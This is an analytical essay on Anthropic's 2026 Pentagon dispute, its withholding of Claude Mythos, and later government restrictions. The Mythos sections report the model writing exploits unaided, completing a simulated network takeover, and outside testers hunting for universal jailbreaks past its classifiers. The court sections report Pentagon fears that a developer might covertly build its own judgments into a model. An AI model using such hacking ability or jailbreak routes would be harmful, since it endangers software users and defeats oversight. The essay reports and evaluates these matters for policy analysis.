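OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. According to the extracts it published, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and any surveillance must comply with existing law. OpenAI said it also relied on practical controls: it would run its models only in the cloud rather than on weapons, keep its own safety filters on, and keep employees with security clearances involved.

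Many people thought the surveillance wording was too weak. On March 2 Altman said OpenAI was adding a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. He admitted the rushed announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract only repeats the limits in existing rules, while Anthropic wanted to prohibit something those rules allow. OpenAI replied that its contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits later by rewriting its policy. OpenAI's practical controls may also protect more than Anthropic's terms did, since Anthropic could not check whether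 the Pentagon was following them.

Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to employees, and apologized for its tone after it leaked. Anthropic and the Pentagon may have been close to agreement. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its letter, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts disagree

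Lin suspended the government's orders on March 26. The government then removed its labels and cleared agencies and contractors to continue using Claude, according to PBS News. On April 8 the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military procurement during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

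Both courts later reached full decisions but disagreed about whether the Pentagon had reason to fear Anthropic. In its original four-page justification, the Pentagon said that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Government lawyers later backed away from that argument because Anthropic can't reach a model once it is running on military systems. They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a model before delivering it.

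On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. She noted that officials had kept negotiating after calling the company a threat, and that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

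| Government action | What it prohibited | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, February 27 | Use of Anthropic's technology by any federal agency | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's announcement, February 27 | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Lin blocked it |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Claude in purchases for national security systems | Lin struck it down |
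| Designation under the 2018 law | Claude in the Pentagon's systems and in contractors' work for it | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling. It argued that the ruling would give the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's decision may not be final either. Axios expected the government to appeal it (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

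### What the refusal cost

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract itself, which was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annualized revenue it reported that February. The blacklisting threatened far more revenue. Anthropic told Lin's court that if all the government's orders stood, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put the long-term loss at tens of billions.

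Anthropic could document only much smaller losses. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic's commercial chief, Paul Smith, said this ended more than $100 million in expected sales, and that the dispute had disrupted talks worth about $180 million with financial firms. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the label. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company and said by June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026).

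Some published figures for the designation's cost to Anthropic are too high. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions in lost business, but the evidence Lin summarized describes billions at risk. BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* gives an estimate of $5 billion from court documents. That seems to be a misreading, because $5 billion was roughly Anthropic's total revenue since it started.

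The broadest orders were in force for less than a month before Lin suspended them, and Anthropic's sales kept growing. By early April it put its annual revenue rate at more than $30 billion. It might have grown faster without the dispute, but the damage was far less than it had feared. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that government hostility could still reduce its revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

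### What it brought in

The dispute also brought Anthropic a lot of publicity. On February 28 Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. A month earlier it had been outside the top 100. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that American downloads of Claude rose 51% that day and removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295%. Anthropic said its free users had grown by more than 60% since January and its paying subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year. Some of that growth came before the dispute, because Anthropic had run Super Bowl advertisements in early February.

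At $20 a month, about 420,000 extra subscribers would replace the $100 million a year that the contract could have paid. That seems within reach for an app at the top of the charts, though serving those subscribers costs money and some would soon leave. The publicity may therefore have made up for the lost contract. But replacing the $2 billion that Anthropic could have lost from the threatened blacklisting would take more than 8 million subscribers, which is more than the publicity could have brought in.

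Anthropic also won support from people it might want to hire. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter backing its two limits, and some of them filed a court brief supporting it. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March over her company's deal with the Pentagon. Retired military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians also filed briefs for Anthropic.

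### A price that the Pentagon set

The Pentagon controlled how much Anthropic would lose by refusing, and it wanted the company to suffer. Five days before the refusal, Fortune (2026) reported that a senior official had promised to make sure Anthropic would "pay a price". By contrast, OpenAI chose how long to hold back GPT-2, and Anthropic could estimate the sales it would lose by excluding Chinese-owned companies.

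That makes a planned publicity stunt less likely, because a company planning one would want to limit the loss in advance. If Anthropic saw a one-in-ten chance of losing $3 billion, that alone would add $300 million to the expected cost, three times the most the contract could pay in a year. Anthropic also couldn't count on the public's response. The day before it refused, Fortune wrote that the company faced perhaps the biggest crisis in its history.

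Still, Anthropic had some idea of what it was risking. Hegseth had named the penalties two days earlier, and Amodei may have expected the courts to block the worst of them. Giving in also had risks. It could have damaged trust in Amodei within the AI industry, as Fortune noted, and Google's experience with Project Maven had shown that employees could push back against military work. Amodei had also tied his own hands, in Fearon's sense, by calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons in his January essay. Backing down a month later would have been embarrassing.

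Anthropic kept its promise this time. But earlier that week, on the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, it had dropped its promise to pause. A long pause would almost certainly have cost Anthropic money and might have put most of its revenue at risk, whereas refusing the Pentagon was certain to bring only a small loss, with the rest of the cost uncertain. Outsiders can infer that Anthropic will take a serious financial risk for a principle, but not that it will accept a loss of any size.

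Lin's ruling complicates this reading because she concluded that the government punished Anthropic for its public criticism, not for its position in the negotiations. If she is right, a quiet refusal might have lost Anthropic little more than the contract, and most of the extra risk came from the same publicity that attracted new customers. But Anthropic may not have been able to keep the dispute quiet, since newspapers had been covering it since January and Hegseth had commented on it himself.

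How Anthropic's competitors responded is better evidence of its sincerity than the size of its losses. OpenAI and xAI both accepted the Pentagon's demands, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Commercial interest would therefore not have led every AI company to refuse, although OpenAI had the extra incentive of replacing a rival.

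Even the Pentagon seems to have believed that Anthropic was sincere, although Hegseth accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling". His lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly build its principles into military software, which a company would be unlikely to do unless it meant what it said.

### Objections to the refusal

Some critics accept that Anthropic took a risk but question the principle behind it. Amodei said that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense and offered to help the Pentagon make them reliable, so he did not oppose them as such. In these critics' view, Anthropic was avoiding blame for accidents by saying its product wasn't ready, and it will presumably sell the product for that use once it works.

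That is a fair description of the weapons limit, and Anthropic never claimed to be pacifist. But we would expect a company that cares about safety to refuse to sell a system for a job it can't do safely. The Pentagon was also willing to take responsibility for how it used Claude, so a company worried only about blame would have had less reason to refuse. Unlike the weapons limit, the surveillance limit did not depend mainly on reliability. Claude would become more useful for mass surveillance as it improved, so Anthropic's concern would grow.

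The Pentagon also said the limits were unnecessary because mass surveillance of Americans without legal authority was already illegal and its own policy on autonomous weapons already required human judgment. But the limits did make a difference. American agencies can buy people's location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI can combine such records into a detailed picture of millions of lives. The Pentagon can also rewrite its weapons policy without asking Congress. If the limits had been redundant, Anthropic would have put its business at risk and disrupted the military's work to keep two sentences that changed nothing, though it could reply that the Pentagon would then have lost nothing by leaving them in.

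The most serious objection is that decisions about how the military fights belong to an elected government rather than to Amodei. If every supplier attached its own moral conditions, commanders would have to check the terms of service before acting. Michael raised an extreme case in December 2025, when he asked Amodei what would happen if missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. Michael later told Lin's court that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. Anthropic has said that its proposed terms always allowed missile defense.

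A government's right to decide how it uses weapons doesn't oblige every company to sell them. The Pentagon could buy from someone else, as Lin acknowledged, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. But this argument gets weaker as fewer companies can build the best models. If all of those companies had refused, a handful of executives would have set limits on the military that Congress had not. Someone could believe that Anthropic was sincere and still think the decision belonged to elected officials.

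### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft had withdrawn services from a military customer five months earlier, also over surveillance. In August 2025, *The Guardian* and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls by millions of Palestinians. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. On September 25, Brad Smith told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report and that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. He said the company did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

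Microsoft didn't say how much revenue it gave up, but it kept its other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity. Employees had objected to its work for the military for months, and some had occupied Smith's office in August. A company indifferent to Palestinians' privacy might well have dropped one customer's services to end the scandal, much as Google left Project Maven. Microsoft could also estimate the cost beforehand, and Israel did not try to turn Microsoft's other customers against it. Anthropic's decision is stronger evidence of conviction because it refused before anyone had shown that the Pentagon was misusing Claude, and even though the Pentagon had promised to retaliate.

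Microsoft applied a broader principle, however. It acted to protect foreigners under military occupation, while Anthropic's surveillance limit protected only Americans. Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have stopped an American agency from surveilling people abroad as Unit 8200 surveilled Palestinians.

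## February to June 2026: holding back Claude Mythos

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon, it was deciding what to do with Claude Mythos Preview, by far its most capable model. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on February 24, the day the company dropped its promise to pause and Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. The company had first spent 24 hours reviewing how the model behaved. It had never done such a review before letting employees use a model.

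The public heard about Mythos by accident in late March, when a badly configured website exposed a draft blog post. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the draft warned of coming models that could exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic's official announcement on April 7, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In many cases, the model had also written, without human help, an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to crash or break into a system.

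Anthropic said it did not plan to make Claude Mythos generally available. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. They were supposed to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers got a similar tool. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free usage ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. These prices were five times those of Anthropic's Opus models.

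Neither the law nor the new version of the RSP required the restriction. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". The April announcement also included a plan to end the restriction by building safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs, trying them on a less capable Opus model, and eventually offering Mythos-class models to everyone.

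On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to its partners. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 40% of the price of Mythos Preview. Three days later, a government order took Fable 5 off the market until July.

### Three explanations

Anthropic said it had restricted Mythos because the model was dangerous. Skeptics suspected that the company lacked the chips to serve everyone or wanted the attention. All three explanations could be partly true, but an outsider would expect different things under each.

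| Evidence | If the reason was danger | If it was a shortage of chips | If it was publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of general release | When safeguards are ready | When more chips arrive | When the attention has paid off, perhaps before a share sale |
| Price | No particular level | High at first, lower later | Free or cheap for famous partners |
| New computing deals | Not needed before release | Needed before release | Irrelevant |
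| Safeguards at release | Strong, even if they cost sales | Much like those on earlier models | Easy to notice but cheap |
| Independent tests | A large jump in hacking ability | No particular result | Less than the company claimed |

### How dangerous the model was

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos in April. The institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also tested whether Mythos could take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

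The simulation was easier to attack than most real networks because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded only that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once it had gained access. In May a newer version finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts and completed a second one that no earlier model had completed, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

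*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them, which the public debate had conflated. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks that mostly measure exploitation. It estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a possible range of three to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models because they relied on results for an early version of Mythos, or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

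It is less clear that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. In April, the number of serious flaws made public at 21 large organizations was 142% above the 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic was paying for up to $100 million of searching, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The start-up AISLE said that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a data-transfer program that its developers had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

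Security experts were similarly divided. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology said many professors in his field considered Mythos more or less what they had expected. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it important but not apocalyptic, and compared the British test to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Marcus, citing the security researcher Heidy Khlaaf, bet in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that the model was probably less bad than reported. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, was more worried. He told Platformer that Glasswing was "really necessary" because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would catch up at finding bugs in about six months.

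These views overlap, since hardly anyone denied that Mythos was better at turning a known flaw into a working attack. Swire named that as one of the main risks. A model with that ability is dangerous even if it finds no new flaws, because many computers run outdated software. Anthropic may have overstated how unusual Mythos was at finding bugs, but the tests support its reason for not selling the model to everyone.

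### The shortage of chips

The investor Ben Pouladian proposed the capacity explanation on the day of the announcement. In *The Compute Confession* (2026), he argued that the main constraint was hardware and told readers to look at the price list rather than the safety claims. That week, OpenAI boasted in a note to investors that it was adding computing capacity faster than Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI estimated that it had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and Anthropic 1.4, Quartz (2026) reported. The note also cited the analyst Ben Thompson's suggestion that a lack of computing capacity had influenced the Mythos decision, according to The Edge Singapore.

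OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for investors, so its note is not neutral evidence. But Anthropic was struggling to keep its services online that spring. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that the accusation had grown louder by May, partly because of those failures.

In late April, Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organizations to Glasswing, which would have more than doubled the number of users, but the White House objected, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). A newspaper reported that officials doubted whether the company had enough computing power. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that there was a shortage, saying "Compute is not a constraint" in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

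Amodei was less categorical in a Bloomberg interview published on June 17, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He said Anthropic had planned for computing to grow tenfold in a year, but revenue had more than tripled in one quarter, a pace that would multiply it by about 80 in a year. He thought the company could get large amounts of computing if it had more than a couple of months, and he expected further deals with Google and Amazon. If so, capacity was tight in April and easier to find by summer. The timing of the June release and the price cut therefore both fit the capacity explanation about as well as the safety one.

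The terms of the release also show that chips were still scarce. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra charge only until June 22. After that, they would have to buy credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to return the model to its normal plans.

Yet a chip shortage does not explain why Anthropic turned away customers who would have paid. A company with too few chips can raise its price until demand falls to what it can serve, and Anthropic had already set a price. If Mythos needed five times as much computing per token as Opus and sold for five times as much, Anthropic would earn the same from a chip whichever model it ran. It could then have sold Mythos to any bank or software company that wanted it without losing money elsewhere. Instead, it chose customers according to whether they maintained important software. In June, still short of chips, it gave everyone access and rationed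 use with credits, which it could have done in April.

The chip shortage probably made the decision easier. In the earlier example of two labs, a lack of chips halved the sales lost to a delay. The shortage must have reduced Anthropic's lost sales in a similar way, because the company could use its chips to serve customers of its older models.

### The safeguards at release

Fable 5 came with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When one flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, though the biology and chemistry classifiers were so broad that they caught most requests on those subjects. It paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works on a wide range of requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the AI Security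 Institute made progress toward one in a short first test. Anthropic conceded that it could probably never rule out such jailbreaks, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch them.

Restrictions this broad reduce sales to biologists and security companies. They also save almost no computing power, because more than 95% of sessions never trigger them. A company that had held the model back only because it lacked chips would have had little reason to add these restrictions, so they are the best evidence that danger was a large part of the decision.

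Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* discusses why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos was as dangerous as it claimed, a question raised by cynics. Anthropic had announced in April that it would do so once it had suitable safeguards, which partly answers the question but doesn't explain the speed of the release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company went from considering every existing safeguard inadequate to a public launch in less than three months. Anthropic said that it wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, and that it had accepted overly broad filters to do so. This suggests that Anthropic was under commercial pressure to launch quickly but was unwilling to release Fable before it thought it could do so safely.

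### The publicity

Swire called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else". It made Anthropic look technically ahead and responsible while the company was considering going public. Banks in Germany said they were consulting the authorities, and the Bank of England stepped up its testing of AI risks. Swire also noted that security officers and vendors have reason to stress the worst outcomes, so some of the alarm came from people who benefited from it.

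People immediately compared Mythos with GPT-2, the last model a major developer had called too dangerous for the public, in 2019. But Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, distinguishes OpenAI's vague worry about what GPT-2 might do from Anthropic's specific fear of attacks on nearly all software. He also argues that a bluff would soon have backfired, because the partners included Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI products and had every reason to complain if Mythos turned out to be ordinary. Anthropic also let a government institute test the model, and curl's maintainer was free to publish his unflattering results.

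Anthropic could have gotten attention by releasing the best model in the world, and it would have collected the revenue too. Publicity therefore seems to have been a benefit of the delay rather than the reason for it. An estimate of what the delay cost Anthropic still has to subtract the value of that publicity and of the goodwill of the launch partners, several of which were Anthropic's investors, suppliers or large customers.

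### What the delay cost

In October, Amodei defended Anthropic's record against Nathan Calvin in a post reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but did not release one generally until June, and so "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Not all of those months were a sacrifice, because Anthropic would probably have spent some or all of the six weeks between February 24 and April 7 testing the model anyway, as any developer does before selling one. The nine weeks from April 7 to June 9 are easier to count as a delay, because partners were already using the model by then. Anthropic's own engineers could use Mythos from February, so the company probably gave up little of its lead in research, though it did give up part of its lead in what it sold.

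Anthropic's revenue grew so quickly in 2026 that the delay seems at first to have cost it nothing. *Fortune* reported from a securities filing that revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, about 47% more than in the second, and that second-quarter revenue was about 144% more than in the first. Those percentages imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second.

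| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter | Could the public buy a Mythos-class model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | About $4.7 billion | – | No |
| Second | About $11.6 billion | About 144% | For three days |
| Third | $17 billion | About 47% | Yes |

Revenue growth is a poor measure of how withholding the model affected sales, because revenue depends on much else, including how well older products sell and how many chips are available to run them. Growth slowed sharply once Fable 5 was back, but that doesn't mean withholding the model had helped sales or that releasing it hurt them.

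About 40% of the second-quarter increase in revenue also came from growth before Anthropic announced Mythos. In early April, Anthropic put its annual revenue rate at more than $30 billion, or at least $7.5 billion a quarter. If sales had then stopped growing, second-quarter revenue would still have been nearly 60% higher than in the first quarter.

Any revenue Anthropic gave up is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by releasing the model in April. Nobody can observe the second figure, but Anthropic has data that would help estimate it. It could compare the spending of Glasswing partners with that of similar companies that had no access. It could also count the customers who moved to GPT-5.5 between April and June, and measure how much existing customers' bills rose when Fable 5 came back in July. Without such data, outsiders can only estimate the lost revenue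 under different assumptions.

Anthropic's sales averaged about $900 million a week in the second quarter, or roughly $8 billion over the nine weeks. If a general release would have raised sales by 10%, the delay cost Anthropic about $800 million in revenue. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026), a video by a careers-advice charity, argued that Anthropic was losing billions. Even a $2 billion loss would mean that a general release would have raised sales by 25%. That is possible for a model so far ahead, but not if Anthropic had too few chips to serve the extra demand. Several hundred million dollars seems a reasonable guess, and the net loss would be smaller because Anthropic avoided the cost of running the model for those customers. The $100 million in credits adds less than that amount to the loss, because Anthropic valued the credits at its own selling price.

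The loss was therefore probably as large as anything Anthropic gave up by cutting off Chinese-owned companies, though it was a much smaller share of revenue. Unlike the ban, the loss lasted only nine weeks. Fable 5 still led on nearly all the benchmarks Anthropic reported in June, so the company could still make money from some of its lead.

### How long a head start should last

A delay of this kind is useful only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the decision to delay. A lab has a new AI model that is good at both attack and defense, and it chooses a window, the number of weeks when only defenders may use the model. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The lab can also embargo the model, so that neither side gets it.

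Once the lab has chosen, a defender and an attacker race over each software flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take about nine weeks to install it, which is the software industry's average. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backward from a published patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and its AI model determines the chance of success. If a step succeeds with probability *p* each week, it takes 1/*p* weeks on average, so adding up these times shows who tends to finish first. With the paper's success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and leaving aside attacks that start from a patch, the race over a single flaw looks like this:

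| Who has Mythos | Average time to a working exploit | Average time to a shipped patch | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both sides use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Everybody | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving Mythos to everyone speeds up both attackers and defenders, but it helps attackers more because they have less to do and because Mythos improved most at writing exploits. An embargo leaves attackers slightly ahead. Defenders gain the advantage only when they alone have the better model.

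The lab's payoff in the model is the defenders' welfare minus a fixed cost for each week of waiting. When attackers and defenders compete over two flaws, the best early-access window is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under a public release. Landolt and colleagues also varied the success rates within their margins of error. Some period of early access was best in 80 to 95% of the runs, depending on which models they compared.

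The figure of 168 days is less certain than that general conclusion. GPT-5.1 estimated the success rates from published benchmark results while playing five kinds of security expert. The researchers had no data on what a week's delay costs a lab, so they tried a range of values. The 168-day figure assumes that a week's delay costs one-twentieth as much as the damage from a week of unhindered attacks on one flaw. A higher cost shortens the window, eventually to nothing. The calculation also assumes that the lab cares about defenders' losses as much as its own, so its estimate of how long to wait isn't evidence of whether Anthropic does.

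Anthropic's delay was nine weeks, much shorter than 24. Users also take nine weeks to install an average patch, so a flaw that a partner fixed on the first day would just about have been closed everywhere by June 9, but anything found later would not. The defenders' advantage continued after the June release because partners kept a version with its hacking abilities unlocked, while Fable 5's classifiers blocked those abilities for everyone else. If the classifiers held, the head start lasted until another developer's model caught up. The paper leaves out safeguards and competing labs, which in this case mattered more than the release date.

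### What defenders did with the time

Mozilla has the clearest results. It used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public release, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said Mythos and other new models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Amazon's cloud business made the more modest claim that Mythos had helped it find further improvements in code it had already tested heavily.

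These are partners' own accounts, and they mostly describe flaws found rather than attacks prevented. Finding flaws was also quicker than fixing them. In mid-April, 99% of the flaws Mythos had discovered were still unpatched, according to Scientific American. Epoch AI thinks Mythos helped most by raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious, which saves time for the people fixing them. Some of the repairs would have happened without Mythos if Anthropic had paid for the same amount of work by an older model. Those repairs are a benefit of Glasswing, but not of withholding Mythos.

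Rivals nearly caught up within months. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that in July the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in general ability, at a fraction of the cost. In early October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. That was six months after the announcement, close to what Stamos had predicted. Defenders therefore had about half a year with a better tool than most attackers, provided that nobody stole Mythos or got past the safeguards. That was useful, but too short to fix software that companies update once a year or not at all.

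A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI offered vetted security workers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refused fewer security requests. It later made a similar version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI restricted only these special versions and put the ordinary GPT-5.5 on general sale that spring. No wave of cyberattacks followed. But GPT-5.5 was weaker than Mythos at writing exploits, so its safe release doesn't prove that Anthropic could have released Mythos safely in April, or show what OpenAI would have done with an equally strong model.

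By June, Anthropic and OpenAI had nearly the same arrangement, with a filtered model for the public and an unfiltered one for approved defenders. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic withheld the whole model until the filters were ready. A company that cared only about revenue would more likely have done what OpenAI did, but a careful company with a less dangerous model might have done so too.

### Who chose the partners

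Critics also objected that a private company had decided who would be protected first. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer, observed that Anthropic now had powerful ways to break into almost all well-known software. Platformer itself worried that this concentrated both power and risk, since the model was now much more attractive to steal. Most of the launch partners were large American companies. A hospital or a foreign bank that wrote its own software had to wait, even though attackers might find it an easier target than Apple.

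Anthropic can answer that repairs to widely used products also protect the people who use them, and it gave money and access to the volunteers who maintain open-source code. It briefed American officials before the launch. In *Project Glasswing*, it suggested that an independent body with members from government and industry might be best placed to run this work in the medium term. The White House resisted when Anthropic tried to give more organizations access, so the company was not alone in keeping the group small.

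Access did widen, and by June several hundred organizations had it, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by Claims Journal, reports an Anthropic executive saying that the number would keep growing. On October 6 the company opened a program with three levels of access, for which any security team could apply. Applying is fairer than waiting for an invitation, but Anthropic still judges the applications. The objection is about Anthropic's authority rather than its motives, and it gets stronger the more seriously one takes the danger. If Mythos was as powerful as Anthropic said, then deciding who could use it was a public matter.

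## June to December 2026: restrictions asked for or ordered by government

From June 2026, the US government was directly involved in deciding who could use the most capable American models, which made restricted releases harder to interpret. No law had required Anthropic to keep Mythos Preview from the public in April, so that decision gave outsiders some evidence of the company's motives. By late June, Anthropic and OpenAI were both limiting their newest models to short lists of partners because officials had ordered or asked them to. Customers couldn't buy the models in either case, but a company indifferent to safety would also obey an order, so obeying one isn't evidence that a company cares about safety.

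### The June executive order

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking agency, uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask officials whether a model qualifies, give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. According to Chatham House, lobbying reportedly shortened the period from 90 days.

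The order calls this framework voluntary and states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security explains that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order doesn't invoke one. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House also wrote on social media that it was not overseeing AI models, because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

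### Anthropic's models go offline

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it didn't, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

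Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". That figure presumably counts everyone who could have used the model, since it had been on sale for three days. The European Union lost the access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered it days earlier. Older Claude models stayed available.

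Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. A 2018 law lets his department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. If there is an unacceptable risk of a product reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, a separate regulation lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a license.

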